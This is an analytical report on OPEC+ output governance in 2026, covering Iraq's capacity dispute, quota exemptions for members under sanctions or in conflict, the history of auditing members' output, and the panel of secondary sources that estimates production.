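In mid-November 2026, OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, said that an "independent and objective process" had established members' capacities for the first time, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026). By then Iraq was already contesting its result. Astakhova and colleagues reported that Iraq considered its preliminary assessment of 4.9 mb/d too low. Bloomberg instead put the assessment at 5.0 mb/d and Iraq's claim at 5.2 mb/d.

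On 30 November, Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy, Mohsen al-Mandalawi, said the country was in talks to raise its quota to 5.9 mb/d (Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026)). Because this figure is a quota and the others are capacities, the table converts between them by assuming that Iraq would take the same proportional cut as in 2022, about 4.7%. Ministers may well choose a different cut.

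| Starting point | Baseline (mb/d) | Resulting quota (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|
| Level used for the 2022 cut | 4.651 | 4.431 |
| Assessed capacity, according to Reuters | 4.9 | 4.67 |
| Assessed capacity, according to Bloomberg | 5.0 | 4.76 |
| Capacity claimed by Iraq, according to Bloomberg | 5.2 | 4.95 |
| Baseline needed for the quota Iraq wants | 6.19 | 5.9 |

Even the lowest assessment would therefore raise Iraq's quota by about 0.24 mb/d if the cut stayed the same. Assessing capacity at 5.2 mb/d instead of 4.9 would add another 0.29 mb/d. That additional oil would bring in about $26 million a day, or $9.5 billion a year, at the Brent price of $90.84 a barrel the Associated Press reported for 27 November, before costs and any fall in the price.

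A quota of 5.9 mb/d is much harder to justify. It is 0.7 mb/d more than Iraq reportedly says it can sustain, so it would not limit Iraq until the country had added more than that much capacity. The deputy prime minister may have been counting future projects or making an opening bid. Johnston (2026) called the capacity estimate Iraq wanted "unreasonably high" in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*.

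People with knowledge of the review told Reuters that Kazakhstan also thought its figure was too low. Its energy ministry denied this, and a spokesperson said reports of dissatisfaction "do not correspond to reality" (Birbayeva (2026), in *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability*). Kazakhstan would have an unusual advantage in such a dispute because it has shown how much its fields can produce by repeatedly exceeding its quota, while a member that complied can only offer estimates.

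On 29 November, OPEC+ members agreed to "endorse the outcome" of the assessment as a reference for the 2027 baselines, but let some countries continue talking to the consultants until the end of March 2027, according to Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026). Ministers will decide on production levels on 6 June 2027, or sooner if the market allows. The 2027 baselines may therefore come when the year is nearly half over, and the consultants could still be discussing them when the round for 2028 is due to begin.

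Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad, called the outcome "a decision not to decide" in AFP's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). That fairly describes the quotas, but the group kept the assessment. Iraq had delayed the review without persuading the other members to abandon it.

### Iraq's threat to suspend its membership

Iraq could also apply pressure by threatening to leave OPEC or suspend its membership. In June 2026, its oil ministry denied reports that the country might leave, but called for quotas that matched sustainable capacity (Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation*). On 26 November, three days before the OPEC+ meeting, senior Iraqi energy officials discussed suspending membership if the group kept refusing a higher ceiling. One official present told Reuters that they then called Saudi officials, who rejected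 the request. The official also said that Iraq needed the revenue, was under economic pressures that Saudi Arabia did not face, and was no longer willing to hold back its expansion plans.

Reuters published this account on 30 November, and the oil ministry denied it the same day. *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership* (Reuters, 2026) described a split in Baghdad. Some officials think OPEC's limits stop Iraq from using its growing capacity, while others, including people at the oil ministry and the state oil marketer, say membership gives the country influence and supports prices. The denial came from the part of the government that most wants to stay, so it doesn't show that the officials who favoured suspension have changed their minds.

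Reuters also reported that US officials had encouraged Iraq's prime minister over the summer to consider leaving OPEC, when ExxonMobil and Chevron were planning new investments in Iraq. The ministry said that no country had pressured Iraq to leave. It called the capacity question "purely technical" and said that different views were normal in such assessments (Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026)). On 4 December, Al Ghais rejected rumours that members were leaving (Xinhua's *OPEC chief rejects rumors of "weakened" organization* (2026)).

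The threat to leave is credible enough to matter. Angola left after a dispute over about 70,000 b/d, and the UAE left in May 2026 after years of seeking a higher quota. Iraq is OPEC's second-largest producer, so Saudi Arabia has to weigh losing it against giving way, which would prompt similar demands from the other members, as in 2021.

### What an independent audit can settle

The review narrowed the disagreement over Iraq's capacity. The consultants' and the government's reported figures differ by 0.2 to 0.3 mb/d, or 4–6% of that capacity. Engineers can discuss a gap of that size field by field, comparing well tests, decline rates and the capacity of pipelines and pumps. Before the review, ministers had only each government's claim and outside estimates that used different definitions.

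War makes the remaining gap hard to close. The best evidence of capacity is a period of production at full capacity, and Iraq can't provide one while the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz restricts its exports. Once its storage is full, it has to shut even working wells. Such a test would be awkward even in peacetime, because a member with 0.5 mb/d of spare capacity would put 45 million extra barrels on the market in 90 days.

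The consultants also have to decide which wartime losses count. The EIA distinguishes "maximum sustainable capacity", which assumes no disruptions, from "effective capacity", which subtracts losses from wars, sanctions and other events outside a producer's control. OPEC's measure is also called maximum sustainable capacity, but its 90-day limit makes it resemble the EIA's effective capacity.

A hypothetical country's fields could produce 5.2 mb/d in peacetime, but bombing has put 0.4 mb/d out of action for eight months and a blockade has stranded another 1.5. An assessor who ignores the war would put the country's capacity at 5.2 mb/d, and one who subtracts both losses would put it at 3.3. An assessor who subtracts the bomb damage, which will take more than 90 days to repair, but assumes that the sea route will reopen would put it at 4.8. All three figures are defensible, and they differ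 by far more than Iraq's and its consultants' figures do.

Russia presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. It produced 8.4 mb/d in October 2026 against a quota of almost 10 mb/d, according to Leon. If Ukrainian attacks explain the shortfall and Russia can repair the damage quickly, its capacity may be close to its quota. If some of the loss is permanent, a baseline near the old level would let Russia count production it had already lost as a cut. A consultant can estimate how long repairs will take but can't predict when the war will end. Leon noted that every underproducing country "has a credible argument that the shortfall is temporary".

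An audit also cannot settle how ministers should share a quota. Iraq bases its case partly on its need to pay for reconstruction, and the 1986 criteria similarly included population and foreign debt. Even if DeGolyer and MacNaughton measured Iraq's capacity exactly, ministers would still have to decide whether a poorer country should cut less than a richer one with the same capacity, and Iraq would have to agree.

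The dispute has little effect on output for now, because many members are already below their quotas. When exports recover, idle capacity will return and the baselines will start to affect output. Leon expects OPEC+ to be oversupplying the market by 1.5 mb/d at the start of 2027, which could force the group to divide real cuts among its members just as they are pressing for higher baselines.

Johnston argues for realistic and more frequent capacity estimates. Frequent reviews would lower the stakes, since a country that thought its figure too low could try again the next year instead of waiting several years. They would also let the assessors replace guesses about wartime damage with evidence. But they would give members a new reason each year to expand capacity. If Iraq goes ahead with its projects, drilling could get it the higher figure it failed to get in November, and its competitors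 would have good reason to drill too.

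## Exempting members under sanctions or in conflict

A country without a quota gains nothing from a higher baseline. Iran, Libya and Venezuela have had no quotas for years but remain full members of OPEC. They attend its meetings and, because OPEC decides by consensus, have a say in how much the other members cut. Each owes the same annual fee as Saudi Arabia, about €2.8 million, according to Ghaddar, Rasheed and Parraga (2026), in *US pushed Venezuela, Iraq to consider leaving OPEC, sources say*.

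An exempt member may pump as much as it can. It never owes compensation cuts, and OPEC+ leaves it out when calculating conformity. But its oil affects the price as much as any other member's. If the members with quotas cut 1.0 mb/d while exempt members add 0.4 mb/d, the group's output falls by only 0.6 mb/d.

Exempt members produce a large share of OPEC's oil. Argus Media estimated that in November 2025, before the Iran war, Iran produced 3.34 mb/d, Libya 1.32 and Venezuela 1.00, together about a fifth of OPEC's 28.69 mb/d. In the wider alliance, Mexico joins the discussions but doesn't follow the quotas. The IEA's figures for December 2025 show that countries with targets produced 36.19 of the alliance's 43.29 mb/d, so about one barrel in six came from a country without a target.

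Ministers have practical reasons for granting exemptions. A country under embargo or at war has often lost more output than it would have to cut under any quota. Its government may also be unable to carry out a cut. In Libya, armed groups have repeatedly shut and reopened ports and oilfields against the government's wishes. And a government that has just lost much of its revenue would struggle to defend a voluntary cut at home, especially if other members had taken its customers. Iran made this complaint about other members in 2016, after most of the sanctions on it had ended.

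### Exemptions since the 1990s

| Country | Period without a quota | Main reason | Output early on (mb/d) | Later output (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1990s to 2016 | UN sanctions, then war | 0.3 (1991) | 4.56 (2016 reference level) |
| Nigeria | 2017 and 2018 | Militant attacks on pipelines | 1.63 (October 2016) | 1.74 (2018 reference level) |
| Libya | Since 2017 | Civil conflict | 0.53 (October 2016) | 1.30 (May 2026) |
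| Iran | Since 2019 | US sanctions | 2.8 (December 2018) | 2.65 (May 2026) |
| Venezuela | Since 2019 | Industrial collapse, US sanctions | 1.15 (December 2018) | 1.10 (May 2026) |

Iraq's exemption long outlasted the reason for it. The country was pumping about 4 mb/d by 2015, more than in any year before the sanctions. By then the exemption had little effect, because OPEC had replaced individual quotas with a collective ceiling at the end of 2011. When ministers brought individual quotas back in November 2016, Iraq asked to stay exempt because it was fighting Islamic State. The ministers refused, and Iraq accepted a quota of 4.351 mb/d, 0.21 mb/d below its reference level.

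Iran got gentler treatment in the same agreement. It nominally took a cut of about 4.5%, like most other members, but ministers applied the cut to a reference level of 3.975 mb/d when Iran was producing only about 3.7 mb/d. The resulting quota of 3.797 mb/d let Iran increase output by 90,000 b/d. OPEC exempted Iran two years later, after the United States had reimposed oil sanctions.

Nigeria is the only member that has moved from an exemption to a quota since OPEC+ began, and the move took about 18 months. In July 2017 Nigeria offered to limit its output to 1.8 mb/d once production had settled at that level. That November it accepted an informal ceiling of 2.8 mb/d on its and Libya's combined output. Its formal quota of 1.685 mb/d began in January 2019.

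### How much of the cut Libya's recoveries offset

In January 2020, forces allied with the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar blockaded the country's oil ports, and output fell from more than 1 mb/d to around 0.1 mb/d. The blockade ended in September. In October, OPEC members with quotas cut another 0.10 mb/d and reached 101% compliance, but OPEC's total output still rose by 0.21 mb/d, according to investingLive's *OPEC October oil output rose on Libyan supply* (2020). The exempt members had therefore added about 0.31 mb/d, about three times what the others cut.

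Libya's output kept recovering until the end of the year. The table compares this with its recovery in 2016–17, using approximate secondary-source figures and the cut promised by the whole alliance.

| | 2016–17 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Libyan output at the start (mb/d) | 0.53 (October 2016) | 0.16 (September 2020) |
| Libyan output at the end (mb/d) | 1.00 (July 2017) | 1.22 (December 2020) |
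| Increase (mb/d) | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| Cut promised by OPEC+ (mb/d) | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Share of the cut offset | 26% | 14% |

The earlier recovery was less than half as large, but it offset nearly twice the share of the cut because the cut was much smaller. Nigeria added another 0.12 mb/d in the same months, which brought the total offset to about a third of the cut. Brent crude fell from about $55 a barrel at the start of 2017 to below $45 in June. The extra oil from exempt members was only part of the cause, since US production grew by a similar amount.

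OPEC+ had planned to return 1.9 mb/d to the market in January 2021. In December 2020 it reduced this increase to 0.5 mb/d, so members with quotas held back 1.4 mb/d more than planned, somewhat more than Libya had added. New lockdowns were also reducing demand, and ministers might have delayed part of the increase anyway.

Exempt members can help the others too. During 2019, Iranian and Venezuelan output fell by a combined 1.1 mb/d, almost as much as the 1.2 mb/d that the rest of OPEC+ had promised to cut that year. Sanctions and Venezuela's industrial decline nearly doubled the effect of the agreement without reducing the other members' sales.

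### Ending an exemption

OPEC+ has no agreed test for when an exemption should end. One month's output would be a poor test, because Libya's output has collapsed several times since 2017, most recently in 2024 during a dispute over control of its central bank. A better rule might require a country to produce at least 80% of its pre-crisis output for six months in a row. Libya pumped about 1.6 mb/d before its 2011 civil war, so its threshold would be 1.28 mb/d. Libya produced slightly more than that in both November 2025 and May 2026, so it may already qualify for a quota. Venezuela would not qualify, because its output is little more than half of its 2016 reference level.

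A returning member also needs a baseline, and it can make a good case for more than one. Venezuela could propose its 2016 reference level of 2.067 mb/d, while other members could propose its current output of around 1.1 mb/d. The higher figure would let Venezuela expand for years before its quota limited its output. Iran got a baseline well above its output in 2016, when it was recovering from sanctions. Using recent output would again reward a member for raising production just before the talks.

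The figures for such talks are also least reliable where sanctions encourage exporters to hide their cargoes. Argus estimated Venezuelan output at 1.00 mb/d in both October and November 2025. Argus Media reported that the IEA had a nearly identical figure for October but thought output then fell by 0.15 mb/d, to 0.86 mb/d, as sanctions and tension with the United States made the oil harder to sell.

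### Would members leave without exemptions?

The usual defence of exemptions is that members under sanctions or in conflict might leave the group without them. Indonesia's case gives this some support, since it suspended its membership in November 2016 rather than make the cut of about 37,000 b/d that ministers asked for. But Indonesia was a net oil importer, so it had less to gain from high prices than Iran or Libya.

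An exempt member isn't holding back production, so if it left, the group would lose no current restraint, only the chance of restraint later. Iraq and Nigeria both accepted quotas after their exemptions, and persuading them would probably have been harder if they had left and first had to rejoin. The benefit of keeping an exempt member depends on whether it obeys its quota once its exemption ends, and Iraq has often exceeded its own.

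Exemptions also encourage other requests. In 2016 Iraq asked for one because it was fighting a war. Its case was as good as some that ministers had accepted, but it was producing nine times as much oil as Libya, so exempting it would have left much more oil outside the agreement. The size of a member's production therefore seems to have mattered as well as hardship, although no published rule mentions it.

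### Iran, Libya and Venezuela in December 2026

All three countries are still exempt. Iran's exemption has little practical effect because a US naval blockade limits its exports far more tightly than a quota would. The trade magazine Petroleum Economist estimated that Iranian output fell by 0.25 mb/d in May 2026, to 2.65 mb/d. By October, according to Johnston, output was at its lowest since the 1980s, which implies that it was below its mid-2020 level of roughly 1.9 mb/d. OPEC+ had chosen October as one of the three months for calculating Iran's 2027 capacity figure.

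If the blockade ended and Iran returned to its November 2025 output, it would add at least 1.4 mb/d, and because Iran is exempt, no quota would limit the increase. Leon already expects a surplus of about that size at the start of 2027, so the other members might have to make room for Iran while trying to recover their own lost sales.

Libya's output has been much steadier. Subtracting the other members' output from Petroleum Economist's OPEC total leaves about 1.30 mb/d for Libya in May, almost the same as before the war. Its tankers load in the Mediterranean and don't need to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so Libya has been able to sell its usual volume at wartime prices.

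Venezuela's output is growing slowly, and the dispute is over its OPEC membership. After US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the State Department discussed with Venezuelan officials whether the country should leave OPEC, according to Ghaddar and colleagues. Their sources said that Washington, which controls Venezuela's access to state funds, also stopped it from paying this year's OPEC fee. The fee roughly equals the value of an hour of Venezuela's oil output, so blocking it was mainly a political signal. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, persuaded the Trump administration to drop the matter over the summer, and in August Trump said the decision was up to Venezuela.

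The State Department confirmed that it reviews Venezuela's spending requests but didn't answer questions about the fee. An official said that lower-level staff might have raised the question of leaving OPEC, but that senior officials had not. This is compatible with most of the sources' account.

Venezuela has no quota, so leaving OPEC would not let it pump more oil today. In *Leaving OPEC won’t give Venezuela its oil back*, Bakr (2026) argued that the country would give up political leverage without significantly raising production. That is convincing for the next few years, when Venezuela's worn-out oil industry will limit output. But US officials wanted American companies to rebuild the industry and worried that OPEC might eventually restrict it. A company planning to invest for 20 years has reason to care about how an exemption ends, and OPEC can't tell investors how that will happen.

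### Quotas that war has made irrelevant

With exports through the Strait of Hormuz disrupted, several Gulf producers' quotas limited nothing for most of 2026. In June, Oil & Gas 360's *OPEC oil output lowest since at least 2000* (2026) reported the result of a Reuters survey of the group. Petroleum Economist's figures for May show how far some members were below their quotas:

| Country | Quota (mb/d) | Output (mb/d) | Output as a share of quota |
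|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.23 | 6.60 | 65% |
| Iraq | 4.33 | 1.40 | 32% |
| Kuwait | 2.61 | 0.59 | 23% |

These countries were in much the same position as Iran, but OPEC+ still counted them when measuring compliance, with absurd results. Petroleum Economist put Iraq's compliance at 168%, by adding its shortfall as a percentage of quota to 100%, and called the equivalent figure for the eight OPEC members with quotas "highly misleading". OPEC+'s own formula, which divides the actual cut by the promised one, gives about 1,000%, because Iraq had promised to cut about 0.32 mb/d from its baseline of 4.651 mb/d and was producing 3.25 mb/d below it. An average that includes such figures can hide overproduction elsewhere, such as Kazakhstan's, which was 0.27 mb/d over its quota that month.

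Keeping the quotas lets them apply again as soon as exports recover, without a negotiation. Iraq brought its exports back by offering steep discounts and using tankers that shuttled through the strait, as Johnston described. By October it was producing 4.49 mb/d, according to EconoTimes' *OPEC Crude Output Climbed to 27.16 Million Bpd in October* (2026). That was about 60,000 b/d over its target, five months after it had been producing a third of its quota. Libya, by contrast, had no target when it recovered in 2020.

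OPEC+ could use the same approach for countries under sanctions. It could give Iran a quota near its pre-sanctions output instead of an exemption, and the quota would have no effect until exports recovered. The 2016 agreement came close to this. Iran would probably demand a generous figure, but ministers would at least settle it before the oil returned. They could leave such quotas out of the conformity average until they took effect.

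Whether Saudi Arabia's quota has started to matter again depends on which production figure ministers use. The kingdom told OPEC that it produced 10.563 mb/d in October, 85,000 b/d above its target, according to Reuters' *OPEC+ oil output in October nears pre-Iran war rate* (2026). The secondary-source figure in the same OPEC report was 9.19 mb/d, almost 1.3 mb/d below the target.

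## Choosing who measures output

Saudi Arabia itself supplied the higher of the two Saudi figures for October 2026, through what OPEC calls direct communication. The lower one is the average of secondary sources, which OPEC uses to judge compliance. OPEC began judging compliance this way in 1996, fourteen years after it set its first quotas. Before then, it had twice hired accountants to inspect its members' records.

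### Self-reporting and the audit of 1984–85

OPEC's first quotas came with no independent check on output. Each government reported its own production, so one that overproduced could report less than it pumped. Even an honest government could get the number wrong. The National's *Truth, lies and the 'club of Pinocchios'* recalled a Nigerian finance minister complaining that three government departments had widely different estimates of the country's output. Smugglers also took some of the oil before anyone measured it.

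As early as July 1983, a senior delegate said that Nigeria, Iran and the UAE had flouted their quotas, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *OPEC affirms spring pact but argues over violations* (1983). In December 1984 OPEC set up a Ministerial Executive Council of five oil ministers to enforce discipline on prices and production. Seymour's *OPEC Endorses Watchdog Body to Monitor Price and Production Discipline* reported that the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, chaired the council.

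Early in 1985 the council hired Klynveld Kraayenhof, a Dutch accounting firm that later became part of KPMG. Members promised the accountants access to every invoice, account and bill of lading (a carrier's receipt for cargo), according to a passage from Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry reposted as *yergin 1980s* (2019). The firm could have used these papers to find secret price discounts as well as unreported barrels. It also hired Lloyd's of London to track tankers, according to MEES's *OPEC Auditors Ask Lloyds to Track Tankers*. This gave it a check on exports that did not depend on members' paperwork.

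Several members broke their promise to give the accountants access. According to Demott's *Twinkle, Twinkle, Fading Star*, Iran and others were still refusing in July 1985 to provide what the accountants needed. In October the council postponed its audit of prices, but MEES's *OPEC's MEC Puts Off Price Audit* reported that the audit of export and production volumes would continue. The price records were probably more embarrassing to members than the volume records, since selling below OPEC's official prices was widespread.

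But the audit did produce results. The CIA's *OPEC* (1985), an intelligence assessment from that June, described ministers at a meeting in Taif, Saudi Arabia, reviewing the auditor's latest report on exports and production. The CIA expected the report to support Yamani's claim that Saudi Arabia alone had made sacrifices. The agency's own estimates for May put Saudi output at 2.7 mb/d against a quota of 4.35, Iran's at 2.6 against 2.30, and the UAE's at 1.2 against 0.95.

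Ministers therefore had a fair idea of who was overproducing, even without every invoice, but they had no way to make those countries stop. In December 1985 OPEC effectively gave up controlling prices and output. Its closing statement reaffirmed all its earlier resolutions, but almost every member had breached or ignored them in the previous six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Drops Its Effort to Control Prices, Output*. Full access would have made the auditors' figures harder to dispute, but it probably would not have saved the quotas.

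### A second audit

OPEC agreed in August 1986 to curb output again, and within days of the new limits taking effect, traders and a Saudi official disagreed about how much Saudi Arabia was producing. Gulf traders who had watched tankers leave the main Saudi ports estimated that the kingdom produced 5.1 million barrels a day in the first five days of September. A Saudi official said output in the first week was below the quota of 4.353 million barrels a day, according to Papers Past's *Saudi Arabia denies oil cheating*.

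Both could have been right. The gap of about 0.75 mb/d comes to 3.7 million barrels over five days, and a very large crude carrier holds about 2 million. Two such ships loading a few days early, from oil already in storage, would explain the difference. The traders themselves expected Saudi output for the full month to be within the quota.

The following year, MEES's *OPEC Secretariat Report Highlights Confusion over Actual Production* described concern within OPEC that neither members nor secondary sources were providing accurate figures. In December 1987 ministers brought the Dutch firm back. Its teams were to visit all 13 members at the same time from mid-February 1988 and report monthly, according to MEES's *Audit Firm to Visit OPEC Member Countries* (1988). MEES's *OPEC Auditors to Start Second Round of Monitoring Visits on 23 May* (1988) reported that the auditors planned to visit the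 12 countries that had signed the December agreement, including Iran, whose participation had been in some doubt.

Simultaneous visits meant no member had to open its records before the others. They also made it harder to attribute a difference between two countries to timing. But a government that knew the inspection date could reduce output from its wells for a few days, and the auditors still needed its permission to enter.

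### Counting tankers without permission

Oil traders had already found a way to measure exports without asking the exporter. In 1980 one of them recruited Conrad Gerber, who founded Petro-Logistics to track tankers and find out what producers "were really doing as distinct to what they said they did", in the words of the company's own history. Gerber had learned some of the skills he needed while helping Rhodesia evade oil sanctions. The firm built up contacts in the Persian Gulf, the Black Sea and West Africa, and sold confidential reports to oil companies and governments, according to its *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy in the Oil Industry*.

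These reports were fast but not always accurate. A press profile that Resilience reposted as *Petro-Logistics is very well connected in the gulf and the Black Sea* says Gerber estimated output before the month ended and once had to raise a Saudi figure by about 7%. For a country pumping 9 mb/d, that would be an error of about 0.6 mb/d, more than many members' entire quotas.

Platts, a price-reporting agency now part of S&P Global, has published a monthly survey of OPEC output since 1988, according to Mollet and Al Muhanna. Unlike Petro-Logistics' confidential reports, the survey was published, so anyone could compare its numbers with a government's claims.

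### Why OPEC adopted outside estimates

OPEC's ministers switched to assessing compliance using production estimates from six secondary sources at their 101st conference, in November 1996, according to Boué (2009), in *How Much Oil Has Venezuela Really Been Producing?*. The first six were the US government, the IEA, two consultancies and two industry newsletters.

The main reason was that few people believed the official figures. The National reported that Venezuela's oil minister, Erwin Arrieta, called OPEC a "club of Pinocchios". Venezuela itself had sent the Secretariat no figures since March of that year, according to MEES's *OPEC's Production And Supply Data* (1996). A rule based on self-reports lets an overproducer withhold its figures, whereas outside firms can publish an estimate without its help.

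The same MEES article explained that OPEC's rules at the time assessed compliance on supply, not wellhead output. Saudi Arabia therefore had a precedent when it asked the secondary sources in 2025 to use supply. But the 2016 agreement specifically referred to production, as a Reuters column republished by CNSS (2017) pointed out.

OPEC also had to decide again who would measure output under that agreement, since it had gone almost five years without individual quotas. At the start of November 2016, ministers had still not chosen which estimates to use, according to S&P Global Platts' *OPEC October Output Surged to New Record of 33.54 Mil Barrels* (2016). Saudi Arabia insisted on the secondary sources. The non-OPEC countries that joined the cuts initially reported their own output, but by 2022 OPEC+ was using the average of the secondary sources for them too.

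### How the two figures can differ

OPEC's monthly report prints the direct communication and the secondary-source average in separate tables. The Saudi figures from its report on October 2026 lead to opposite verdicts:

| Saudi Arabia, October 2026 | Output (mb/d) | Against the 10.478 target | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct communication | 10.563 | +0.085 | 84% |
| Secondary sources | 9.19 | −1.29 | 345% |

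The conformity figures use Saudi Arabia's baseline of 11.004 mb/d and its promised cut of 0.526.

The gap of 1.37 mb/d is unusually large. During 2016 the secondary sources put Saudi output an average of just 72,000 b/d below the government's figure, and never more than 102,000 b/d below it, according to CNSS. When the gap reached 214,000 b/d in February 2017, the Saudi energy ministry responded with a rare public statement attributing the difference to storage. The secondary sources tended to base their Saudi estimates on supply to market, while the government reported what it pumped.

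Storage may also explain the gap in October 2026, but to account for the entire 1.37 mb/d, Saudi Arabia would have had to put about 42 million barrels into tanks in one month. In January 2017, a withdrawal of almost 11 million barrels was unusually large. The outside firms may also have missed cargoes on tankers that were hiding their movements. If so, Saudi Arabia supplied more oil than the average suggests, and its reported conformity is too high.

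The choice of figures can change the measured size of OPEC's total cut. In early 2017, OPEC had cut almost 1.2 mb/d according to members' direct communications but only 0.89 mb/d according to the secondary sources, as reported by the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard. The cut was about a third larger by the members' own figures.

Governments sometimes prefer a higher production figure, even when it puts them further over quota. In 2009 Venezuela claimed to be producing about 2.9 mb/d, while the secondary sources estimated 2.1 and its quota was 1.99. The ministry had hired an inspection company, Inspectorate, to audit its exports, and got its figure by adding its own estimate of domestic consumption. If the higher figure was right, Venezuela was exceeding its quota by 46%. But the government had reasons to prefer that figure, because doubts about the country's output had weakened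 its claim to a larger quota and made the state oil company look badly run.

Much of the disagreement concerned extra-heavy oil, which according to The National made up about a quarter of Venezuelan output. A quarter of 2.9 mb/d is 0.73 mb/d, almost the whole gap. But in a similar dispute three years earlier, Karbuz (*Venezuelan Oil Stats War*, 2006) put the Venezuelan and IEA figures on a comparable basis and still found about half a million b/d missing. Karbuz had run the IEA section that compiled statistics for countries outside the industrialised world, so he knew the data well but was not a neutral party.

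### The Joint Organisations Data Initiative

Most OPEC members also report to the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), which began in 2001. The International Energy Forum now runs it from Riyadh. Governments fill in a common monthly questionnaire covering 42 data points, including production, stocks and the crude that power stations burn. The figures are usually published about two months later. Ministers meeting in early November to set December's quotas would therefore have JODI figures for August, while most secondary sources would have estimates for October.

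JODI is more useful for checking and correcting those estimates later. Mollet and Al Muhanna say the secondary sources increasingly accept Saudi Arabia's submissions and use them as a benchmark. The sources have more reason to doubt Iraq's official data. From September 2017 its oil ministry reported output of 4.36 mb/d month after month, with a single fluctuation of 2,000 b/d. Oilfields have breakdowns and maintenance, so output that steady is hard to believe.

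A JODI figure that matches a member's direct communication doesn't confirm it, because the same government supplied both.

### Replacing the IEA and the EIA

On 31 March 2022 OPEC's ministers replaced the IEA with two consultancies, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. An OPEC+ technical committee had done the same for the wider alliance the day before. Relations with the IEA had been deteriorating. In its 2021 roadmap to net-zero emissions, the IEA had called for no investment in new oil and gas fields, and after Russia invaded Ukraine its director, Fatih Birol, urged OPEC+ to pump more.

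Delegates told S&P Global Commodity Insights (2022) that an anti-fossil-fuel bias had tainted the IEA's data. A source familiar with the discussions said the IEA had "compromised their technical analysis to fit their narrative", and cited how often it revised its figures and how far they were from other agencies' figures. The IEA described its work as "rigorous and objective market information" and said it would publish its monthly OPEC+ production figures for free.

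The public evidence for bias was weak. The example reported in Argus Media's *Opec mulls removing IEA as secondary source* (2022) was a large revision to the IEA's estimates of oil demand, but OPEC used the agency to estimate members' production. The revision may also have been an honest correction, since the IEA had pointed out a growing discrepancy in its stock figures a few weeks earlier. Comparing the agency's past production estimates with the rest of the panel's would have been a better test, but the delegates offered no such comparison.

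On 3 February 2025 the JMMC, the alliance's monitoring committee, dropped Rystad and the EIA from the sources it uses to measure members' output and added Kpler, OilX and ESAI. MEES reported that the decision was unanimous. In Reuters' *OPEC+ rolls over oil policy, ditches US government data* (2025), an OPEC+ source said the EIA was not communicating the information the group required, and denied any political motive. Many readers still suspected a political motive because President Trump had recently called on OPEC to lower oil prices.

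| Period | Official agencies | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2022 | IEA, EIA | Platts, IHS Markit, Argus, Energy Intelligence |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | EIA | Platts, IHS Markit, Argus, Energy Intelligence, Wood Mackenzie, Rystad |
| Since February 2025 | None | Platts, IHS Markit, Argus, Energy Intelligence, Wood Mackenzie, Kpler, OilX, ESAI |

S&P Global now owns both Platts and IHS Markit. If OPEC still counts them separately, one company supplies two of the eight estimates. OilX belongs to another consultancy, Energy Aspects.

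### How independent is the panel?

Averaging estimates from several sources reduces the benefit of influencing any one of them. To lower its assessed output by 0.1 mb/d, a member would have to persuade one of eight sources to cut its estimate by 0.8 mb/d, which everyone would notice, or persuade all eight to cut theirs by 0.1 mb/d. Before the 2016 agreement, Iraq wanted a higher baseline, so it gave all the secondary sources field-by-field data to bring their estimates up to its own. Sharing data is a legitimate way to influence a measurer, and it may have improved the estimates, but Iraq chose to become more open just when a higher figure would help it.

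The members also decide who is on the panel. A firm whose estimates are unwelcome can lose its place, and the 2022 complaint treated disagreement with the other sources as a fault. Firms therefore have a reason to keep their estimates close to the average. This weakens the panel, because several estimates are more useful than one only if the firms are willing to disagree.

Money creates another conflict of interest. Panel firms sell data and advice to the oil industry, whose largest businesses include members' state oil companies. The OPEC Secretariat also buys estimates. Petro-Logistics' *OPEC+ Production Monitor* lists it as a subscriber, although Petro-Logistics is not on the panel. But the firms also sell to traders, who can lose a lot of money on inaccurate estimates and would have little reason to keep paying for them. Access may matter more than fees, because officials in the countries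 being measured supply much of the firms' information.

The Saudi dispute of June 2025 shows how hard it is to check the panel's work. Argus estimated production at 9.75 mb/d and S&P Global at 9.54, but OPEC's figure was 9.36. If OPEC had taken a simple average of eight estimates, including those two, the other six would have had to average about 9.27, less than the 9.352 mb/d that Saudi Arabia itself said it had marketed. More likely, some firms sent OPEC a supply figure and published a production figure, or OPEC did not use a simple average that month. Outsiders can't tell which, because OPEC doesn't publish the individual submissions.

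Publishing them would be the most useful reform. OPEC could also use the median estimate, which a single extreme figure can barely move, and appoint firms for fixed terms so that ministers could not remove one during a dispute. The IEA and the EIA still publish their own estimates, and members no longer have any say in whether those count.

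## Estimating a country's output from outside

National oil companies rarely tell outsiders how much their wells produce, so agencies such as the IEA add up what a country does with its crude instead. It can export the oil, refine it at home, burn it in power stations or store it:

production = exports + refinery intake + crude burned for power + change in stocks

The last term is negative when a country sells oil from storage. Analysts must also subtract any crude or diluent the country imported, and leave condensate out of every term if the quota excludes it.

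Mollet and Al Muhanna interviewed the six secondary sources that OPEC used in 2018 and found that all six worked in essentially this way. The sources started from exports, because OPEC members ship almost all of their exported crude by tanker, and outsiders can see the tankers leave. They filled in the other terms from official data, press reports and private contacts in ports, ministries and oil companies. The IEA said in its glossary that it generally left out stock changes, so its estimates were closer to supply than to production.

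### Following the tankers

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). International rules require it on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more that sail between countries, and antennas on the coast and on satellites pick up the signals. Tracking firms turn them into export figures in roughly five steps:

1. Match the tanker's position to a terminal. A crude tanker that stops at Ras Tanura, a Saudi export terminal, has probably loaded there.
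2. Estimate the size of the cargo from the ship's class or from the change in its draught, which is how deep the hull sits in the water.
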